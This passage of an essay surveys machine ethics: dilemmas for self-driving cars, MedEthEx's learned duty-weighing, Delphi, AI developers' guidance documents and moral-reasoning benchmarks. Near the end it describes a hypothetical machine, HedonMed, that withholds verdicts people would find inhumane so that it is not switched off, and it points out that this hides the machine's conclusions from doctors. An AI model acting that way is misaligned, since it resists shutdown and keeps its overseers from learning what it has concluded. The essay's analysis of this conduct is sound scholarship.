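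These answers are about imaginary crashes, so they are weak evidence of what people would buy. They are also consistent with more than one view of morality. Someone might believe that an impartial car is morally best but be unwilling to pay for it. Or they might think it admirable, but not required, for a passenger to die for ten strangers. Asking what is "more moral" does not distinguish these views, because an act can be morally better without being required.

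A consequentialist might even have reason to build a car that favors its passengers. Suppose that every million of these cars would prevent 90 deaths a year, while every million impartial cars would prevent 91. If three million people would buy the car that favors passengers and only one million would buy the impartial one, the first would prevent 270 deaths a year and the second 91. So the burden on passengers can limit how demanding a machine's ethics should be, even though the machine itself could follow a more demanding one.

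### What people expect of a robot

People may already apply a different standard to robots. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) described a runaway mining train that was about to kill four miners. Each participant read about either a human repairman or a repair robot that could switch the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. People more strongly expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed it more than the human when it did not.

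This seems to support a more demanding ethics for machines, but neither the repairman nor the robot has anything to lose by pulling the switch, and the repairman's only burden is the psychological difficulty of killing someone. Participants might have excused him because they imagined his horror, or they might have thought of robots as devices for calculating totals. In a 2016 follow-up by Malle and colleagues, people judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but judged a humanoid one much as they judged a human. Looking human doesn't give a robot any interests, so some of the difference probably comes from how people picture the robot.

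We also sometimes object to a robot deciding by calculation even when it has calculated correctly. Grau discusses a scene in the film *I, Robot* in which a robot saves a policeman who has a 45 per cent chance of survival and leaves a girl whose chance is 11 per cent. The policeman is furious, and says that a human being would have known that 11 per cent was enough. Given those chances, the robot was right unless saving the girl was more than about four times as important as saving him. Someone who thinks children have a much stronger claim to rescue might accept that ratio, but they would then be objecting to how little weight the robot gave the girl, and the same objection would apply to a human rescuer who made the same choice.

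### Principles without second thoughts

The burden a moral theory places on people also limits the harm they do when the theory is wrong. If a human utilitarian concludes that she ought to do something dreadful, reluctance, fatigue and affection will usually hold her back, but a machine that lacked all of these might go ahead.

In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), Shulman and colleagues examine how much consequentialists disagree, and call the points of disagreement "free variables". Hedonists have to decide how much each pleasure and pain is worth, while those who care about preferences have to decide what counts as a preference, and whether satisfying it matters if the person never finds out. All of them need a way to combine different people's well-being. Suppose a machine can bring about a population of ten people with 8 units of well-being each, or one of twenty people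 with 5 each. It should choose the larger population to maximize total well-being (100 instead of 80), but the smaller one to maximize the average.

Human advocates of these theories nevertheless behave rather alike: they give to similar charities, and none of them tries to replace the population. According to *Moral Divergence* (pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala, 2013), a wiki summary of the paper, Shulman and colleagues deny that this is a reason to expect machines with different consequentialist theories to agree in practice. They cite evidence that people's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people give for them are mostly after-the-fact rationalizations. A machine built only on the explicit principle would lack any intuitions its designers had failed to write down.

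The psychological claim is probably too strong, because some utilitarians have given up meat or donated a kidney after reading an argument. But even if it is only partly true, it weakens the case for robot saints. People can live with utilitarians, but the only utilitarians we have met were also ordinary people. Their good behaviour is poor evidence of how a machine would behave if it followed the theory without the rest of human psychology.

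### A machine that learns its own goals

Designers might not have to choose a moral theory. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expects that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, could easily surpass us in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking. He adds that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that they might have less to specify than Bostrom supposes.

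Petersen begins with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if nobody is left to use it. Nobody could write all the answers in advance, so the machine has to learn its goal. Petersen argues that it could do so by using the standard of coherence, which means making all its goals and beliefs fit together without treating any of them as fixed. This is a reply to the objection that a machine cannot learn its goal, because whatever standard it used to correct the goal would be its real goal.

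Coherence over time would then lead the machine to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, and may have to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. The boundaries between selves are weaker still for software, because a program can be copied, split and merged. The machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carried on its goals. Looking back, it would also see no sharp line between itself and its designers, or between their goals and other people's. It would have to make everyone's goals cohere, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

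If Petersen is right, a machine would be impartial because it had no clear boundary between itself and others, without anyone having to remove its selfishness. But seeing no sharp line between oneself and one's predecessors is not a reason to adopt their goals. A son may know exactly why his parents wanted him to be a doctor and still coherently choose to become a baker. Petersen also acknowledges that a coherent agent might want to maximize suffering, and that a machine with a simple, exact goal would have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. If his argument has seven independent steps, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely to give that figure, which seems too high for the step about predecessors.

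### Demands that nobody can meet

Susan Dwyer thinks we already demand too much of machines. In *The Overdemandingness of AI Ethics* (2023), she argues that developers cannot ensure that deep-learning decision systems are trustworthy, or make their workings transparent to most ordinary people. Since "ought implies can", she concludes that nobody is morally obliged to do either. She suspects that AI ethics holds these systems and their makers to higher standards than people apply to one another. She asks why, if the reason is that AI is more powerful than a person, we should judge it with concepts designed for people.

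Her conclusion follows if the obligation is simply to make the system transparent. But many such demands are conditional. For example, a hospital should not use a system to choose patients for surgery unless it can explain the choices. The hospital can meet this demand by not using the system. Similarly, a surgeon who cannot sterilise her instruments has no duty to sterilise them, but she normally has a duty not to operate. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, says that high ethical stakes may be a strong reason not to employ AI. A condition that cannot be met can also be a reason not to employ it.

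Requiring that patients be able to follow an explanation of how a system works can also do harm. Suppose doctors miss five cancers in every hundred and an opaque system misses two. If the hospital rejects the system because most patients could not follow such an explanation, three more cancers in every hundred will go undetected. Few patients could follow an explanation of how their doctor's brain recognises a tumour either. So Dwyer may be right that some of these standards are too high, but the reason would be that enforcing them harms people, not that developers cannot meet them.

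She does not want to give up on ethics and settle for compliance departments, as she thinks business ethics did. She suggests looking for concepts that fit AI better, such as one richer than reliability but weaker than trust. A hospital might then ask how often the system fails, on which patients, and whether anyone would notice. These questions are demanding, but the hospital could answer many of them.

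### Goodness without temptation

A machine that never found ethics hard might not be a moral agent. Drew McDermott (2011), in *What Matters to a Machine?*, argues that ethical decisions involve a conflict between what an agent ought to do and what is in its own interest. A person making such a decision knows what it is like to be tempted. Putting principles labelled "ethical" into a program doesn't make it ethical, as one of McDermott's examples shows. He imagines a program that plans a voyage for a ship carrying slaves. It has explicit principles about the welfare of the people transporting the slaves, and it reasons carefully about how overcrowding might attract attention, but it leaves out the slaves' own interests.

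The slave ship example shows that a machine needs the right principles, but not that it needs to feel temptation. A selfish planner who felt a strong urge to overload the ship would be no better than the program, while a planner who cared about the slaves and freed them without inner struggle would be much better than both. Aristotle thought that a fully virtuous person does the right thing gladly, while someone who has to overcome contrary desires is merely self-controlled. McDermott could reply that even the virtuous person has interests she might have served instead. The robot has no such interests, but this difference seems to affect how much credit she deserves, not whether the slaves go free.

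Sparrow's objection is that moral problems belong to particular people. He imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep his father alive with a reduced quality of life or let him die so that his organs can save three others. Adam consults an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. This makes him seem shallow, though using an app to calculate compound interest would not. He cannot hand this decision over to the app, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own choice. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot feel remorse and lacks the kind of life that gives weight to a wise friend's advice.

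Adam does seem shallow, but he would also be shallow if he obeyed the wisest person he knew without thinking. The example mainly concerns how Adam should use advice, and it doesn't show that the app's advice is wrong. Sparrow accepts that machines will act in situations where ethics matters, and that their choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. He denies only that this would make the machines ethical.

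James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, helps separate these questions by classifying ethical agents. The weakest kind is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The second kind has safety built into its design, and the third reasons explicitly about ethics. Only full ethical agents, such as adult humans, are moral agents in the sense that interests Sparrow. A machine could be far below that level and still treat people better than a full moral agent who was tired or corrupt.

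The nurse who stays four extra hours does more than her duty requires, and her patients have reason to be grateful. If helping can be optional only because it demands a sacrifice, the robot can never go beyond its duty, because it loses nothing by helping. It could still go beyond its instructions, such as by phoning a lonely patient's brother, although developers have reasons to limit good deeds that nobody requested. If it turned every patient on time, it might deserve no praise, but the patients would have no bedsores. If it dropped a patient, the manager who bought it or the engineers who built it would have to answer to her family.

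## Building machines when ethics is complicated

Before engineers build the care home's robot, they have to decide what it should do when a patient asks it not to turn her. If it leaves her alone, she may get a bedsore, but if it keeps asking, it may be pestering someone who knows what she wants. A good nurse can judge which is worse, even if she can't explain how. The robot needs a method for making that judgment, and either somebody must write it or the robot must learn it.

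### Four requirements

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists four qualities a theory should have if it is to guide action. It should be consistent, so that no act is both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should be complete, so that it gives an answer in any dilemma. It should be practical, which the paper explains as "We should be able to follow it." And it should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

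A theory that contradicts itself cannot be true, and conflict with intuition counts against a theory for anyone who trusts the intuitions. But practicality is a poor test of truth, because whether we can follow a theory depends partly on the computing power we have, and a faster computer cannot make a false theory true. Consequentialists can also say that a decision procedure has to be practical but a criterion of rightness does not. Engineers still need a practical theory, because a machine that cannot apply its theory will act on some other basis.

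The team's first program, JEREMY, applies Bentham's utilitarianism and shows how a theory can meet the other requirements but still conflict with intuition. For each act, the user estimates how much each person would enjoy or dislike it, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. Suppose the patient is very likely to find being turned somewhat unpleasant (−0.8), and her daughter is somewhat likely to be delighted (1). If leaving the patient alone scores zero, JEREMY recommends turning her, because her daughter's enjoyment outweighs her discomfort.

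Anderson, Anderson and Armen therefore prefer a theory with several duties, like Ross's. But they object that Ross left conflicts between duties to the agent's judgment, which would let people do whatever they liked and claim that the convenient duty was the stronger one.

### How MedEthEx weighs duties

MedEthEx is a program built to settle one kind of conflict, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a doctor or nurse must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life and to respect the patient's autonomy.

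An ethicist scores both acts on each duty, from −2 if the act seriously violates it to 2 if the act fully satisfies it, and tells the program which act is right. The program then subtracts the wrong act's scores from the right act's. The table shows the results for the four cases MedEthEx learned from.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
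| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A drug to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

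Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores does not work, because no weights fit these cases. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*), while the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *b* to be greater than *a*. Together these imply that 3*a* is greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

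This apparent interaction between the duties partly reflects how they are scored. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more for autonomy than accepting a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.05 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the ethicists' answer every time. So how complicated a rule looks can depend on the scale used.

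MedEthEx instead searches for a set of clauses that covers all the right choices in its training examples and none of the wrong ones. Each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty, and one act is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause. The program found four clauses, which together amount to the principle that a refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to either any preventable harm or the loss of a great benefit.

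Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes a case that was not among the four. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent some mild complications. He understands the risk, and his religious beliefs have long forbidden him to take medicines. Accepting his decision scores −1 for harm, −1 for benefit and 2 for autonomy. Trying again to change his mind scores 1, 1 and −1. The differences in favour of accepting are therefore −2, −2 and 3. One clause requires only an autonomy difference of at least 3, so accepting is preferable. Trying again does not satisfy any clause, because it falls short on autonomy by 3 and no clause allows a shortfall of more than 2. The program therefore recommends accepting his decision, as medical ethicists would.

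The scoring allows 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx gave the expected answer in all 14 outside its training set. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of those answers follow from the training cases without any guesswork. For example, if a doctor should accept a considered refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do him less harm. Only two cases required a guess, those where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. Still, Anderson and Anderson believe nobody had stated the principle before, and a nurse can read it and point out any errors.

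Much of the moral difficulty comes before the scoring. MedEthEx includes questions to guide its user, but somebody still has to judge whether a patient is depressed or has thought the matter through. The program considers only two acts, so it cannot suggest waiting until the painkillers wear off or asking what the patient is afraid of. It leaves out justice, which would matter if another patient needed the same bed. Three duties allow 729 combinations of score differences between the two acts, most of which never arise in this dilemma, and Ross's seven duties would allow 4,782,969.

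*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* objects to building on Ross's duties. It points out that a machine of this kind would never override a fully autonomous refusal, whatever happened to the patient. It proposes a utilitarian machine, HedonMed, that would look for any act that produced enough welfare and would treat autonomy as one important part of welfare. If it ran out of time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb much like Ross's duties. But HedonMed's designers would need a reliable measure of welfare before they could let it overrule a patient who knows what he wants, and MedEthEx needs much less.

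### Principles that test a plan

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that a machine should not learn its principles from examples, because what people do does not show what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, learned to post racist remarks from the people who talked to it. Training a machine on ethicists' opinions would not solve the problem, because there is evidence that ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other people's. Kim and colleagues propose that people write the principles and the machine learn only the facts it needs to apply them.

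They start from what they call an action plan, which says that an agent will do something if certain reasons apply. One principle, adapted from Kant, is that an agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way without defeating the plan. In symbols, the plan passes only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here C(x) means that the reasons apply to person x, A(x) means that x does the act, and the arrow means that x takes the reasons to justify the act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use the siren whenever it would get her somewhere sooner, even if she is only going to lunch. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers might stop making way, and then the siren would no longer get anyone anywhere sooner. Whether they would stop is a factual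 question, which a machine could investigate using data about drivers. The principle then determines what follows from the answer.

Two other principles work in the same way. A plan must not interfere with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent. It must also produce at least as much expected well-being as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

These tests are precise enough for a computer, but they can give bad answers. Kim and colleagues describe a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. Braking passes the test about interfering with others, because the second car may stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Driving on fails, because the driver cannot believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury. The driver should therefore brake, and the other tests are not needed.

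But suppose that braking has a 90 per cent chance of killing three people in the car behind, while driving on would certainly break the pedestrian's leg but do nothing worse. Braking still passes the tests and driving on still fails, so the car brakes, with an expected 2.7 deaths. Kim and colleagues could add a limit on how much risk a plan may impose, but the logic of the tests does not determine where they should set it.

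The result also depends on how someone describes the plan. A thief might say that his reason for stealing a watch applies only to people with his date of birth, and shops could survive if everyone born that day stole. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring the plan to state the most general reasons that the agent believes justify the act. The thief can ask himself whether his date of birth is really part of his reason for stealing, but a machine's plan contains whatever conditions its programmers wrote. Someone still has to judge which of those conditions are morally relevant.

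### Learning from 1.7 million judgments

With Delphi, released in 2021, the Allen Institute for AI tried to avoid writing principles. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how Delphi's developers built a set of 1.7 million examples from existing collections of moral judgments, which paid online workers had made about everyday situations. They trained a language model on these examples. A user could then type in almost any act and get a verdict.

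Delphi could handle exceptions that nobody had listed. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as "bad", even when the user added "during workdays", but as justifiable for someone in a meeting. A programmer writing rules to cover such cases would have to think of meetings, funerals, driving and much else.

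The 90 per cent in the headline is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with people, not moral correctness. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that many of Delphi's examples are not about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "It's bad", is medical advice, and its verdict on a Mormon drinking coffee, "you shouldn't", is a religious rule. An average also doesn't show which answers are wrong. A household robot that made 50 such judgments a day would get about five wrong, and mistakes about knives could do far more harm than mistakes about phone calls.

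Users soon found strange results. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that the system rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the system's answer was that spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Some users got racist and sexist answers, and others got answers in favour of genocide. Within days the developers added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards they made visitors accept conditions before asking anything.

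In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present Delphi as a study of both the promise and the limits of this method. They acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures, and explore combining learned judgments with explicit principles. That would bring Delphi closer to Kim and colleagues' proposal, although it would still learn some of its morality from people's opinions.

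### Guidance in ordinary prose

The companies that make large language models also write long documents about how the models should behave, and use them in training. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But rules cannot cover every situation, and Anthropic worries that training on a narrow rule may teach a model the wrong general lesson. For example, a model that learned to always recommend professional help to upset people, even when this did them no good, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping them.

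Anthropic still forbids Claude to do a few things under any circumstances, such as help anyone make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. It also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight above its other ethical judgments, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on its models nor users can override them. The businesses' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions, along with defaults that context can override. But the model still has to use judgment to work out what people meant by their instructions.

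The two companies are closer on good deeds nobody asked for. Suppose a model that keeps the care home's records discovers that the manager has been hiding patients' falls. OpenAI does not want its models to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But for now it asks Claude to more or less rule out doing so without authorization, because it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. Claude may still raise the matter with the manager and refuse to falsify the records.

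If the manager ignores it, patients may suffer because of this restraint. But models work in so many places that even a low error rate would do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 care homes hide patients' falls, and a model correctly reports 99 per cent of these but also wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the honest homes. It would expose 99 guilty homes and accuse 999 innocent ones. A human employee who knows the home well may have much better evidence, and investigators can question her about it.

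Neither document controls a model the way MedEthEx's clauses determine its advice. Anyone can read the guidance, but training only makes the model more likely to follow it, so developers have to test what the model has learned.

### Marking the reasoning

Most earlier tests of machine morality compared a model's verdicts with people's. This works badly for dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the model's reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it must act itself. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in total. A criterion might be that the reasoning should identify a particular person's interests, or should not recommend something illegal. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically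 important).

A second language model marks the answers. To check its reliability, the researchers had two experts independently mark answers to 100 scenarios, and the experts agreed well. They then tested several candidate models against the experts' labels. The model they chose scored about 76 out of 100 in its worst category, on a measure that penalises both missing a criterion and wrongly giving credit for it. The best candidate scored about 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

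The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but this is some evidence that a model can score well without reaching a favoured verdict. Surprisingly, these good expert essays scored only a little over half of the maximum of 1. They were about 500 words long, and the lists of criteria probably contain more points than a person would choose to make in that space. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a second version of the score corrects for length.

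The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since succeeded by newer models. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it would do. If the same is true of newer models, developers cannot assume that moral reasoning will improve along with their other abilities. In a separate set of 150 examples, which tested whether models could reason within five moral theories, the models tended to favour Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

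A high score shows that a model mentioned the right considerations, but not that it could have found them in a messier situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six language models with professional philosophers and non-experts. On standard moral stories, the models generally did better than the non-experts. When the researchers mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The care home's robot won't be given a written description of the situation, so it will have to notice for itself that a patient is confused.

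The reasoning a model writes down may also differ from the process that produced its answer. For models whose full reasoning is not public, *MoReBench* mostly had to use summaries of it. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem. The models tended to appeal to duties in their reasoning before answering, but more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish giving an appropriate answer from giving it because of the morally relevant considerations. None of these scores shows what a model would do if it could act.

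### Rules that can be read and judgment that must be sampled

The main advantage of a short rule is that we can find its faults by reading it. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a successor to MedEthEx that used six cases to learn when a car should take control from its driver. Under the rule it learned, an act is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane or if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. The rule can therefore favor staying in the lane over an act that would better prevent harm.

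Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into the next lane. Taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the child. By the first of these clauses, taking control is preferable to leaving the driver alone, and by the second, the reverse is true. The principle fits all six training cases, but it fails the consistency requirement in a case any driver could imagine. Anderson and Anderson say more cases would refine it, and their program can request a new feature or a finer scale when two cases look the same but ethicists judge them differently. This would probably correct the mistake, but every correction makes the principle longer and harder to check by reading.

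Nobody can read Delphi or a large language model this way, so we have to test a sample of their answers and infer the rest. If a model makes no mistakes in about 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that it goes wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. To show that it goes wrong in fewer than one in a million, we would need about three million cases and a reliable way to mark the answers. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of case in the sample, and someone trying to mislead the model will look for other kinds.

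Sampling is even less informative if a machine adjusts its answers to suit whoever is testing it. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, HedonMed would have a decisive reason to withhold a verdict if people would find it inhumane enough to switch the machine off. Withholding the verdict is meant to keep the machine's advice acceptable, but it would also prevent doctors from learning that the machine's calculations had led to an inhumane conclusion, which they would need to know.

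Designers can combine the two methods by using fixed rules where a mistake would be disastrous and the forbidden acts are easy to recognise, and learned judgment elsewhere. The care home might forbid its robot from ever using force on a patient, but let it judge how to ask her again. The prohibition will sometimes be wrong, as when grabbing a patient would stop her falling down the stairs. The manager may accept that if she thinks the patient would be safer relying on the banister than on the robot's grip.

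### When ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson would avoid many of these problems by not letting machines make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. In their earlier article, they accept that this restriction may prevent us from using machines as some people would like.

It is unclear how much agreement counts as a consensus. Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with their system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time, so the figure for the other four is 85 per cent. Most of the questions came from cases used to train the system. A majority agreed with the system on every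 question, but at least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the 28. A machine that required unanimity would therefore have had to abstain on 39 per cent of these dilemmas, while one that required only a majority could have decided them all.

The most disputed questions were about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The team had started with this dilemma partly because they thought medical ethicists agreed more than other ethicists. Ethicists can also agree and be wrong. Anderson and Anderson themselves mention slavery as a practice that people once accepted and now condemn.

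One reply to their proposal is that declining to act is also a choice. If the robot does nothing because ethicists disagree about whether to ask the patient again, she stays where she is, just as she would if it had decided to accept her refusal. Similarly, a self-driving car can't postpone deciding whether to brake. Anthropic makes a related point about the absolute prohibitions it sets for Claude. Claude can always obey all of them by refusing to help, but refusing can still be wrong.

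Anderson and Anderson can answer that their proposal is mainly about where to use machines, and that people should decide this before the dilemma arises. This is a good answer when a competent person is available. If a nurse can reach the patient in ten minutes, the robot should call her. But if the only nurse on duty is busy until morning, keeping the robot out of the decision means nobody will make it, and the patient may have a sore by then. The manager would do better to ask the patient in advance what she wants the robot to do when no nurse is free.
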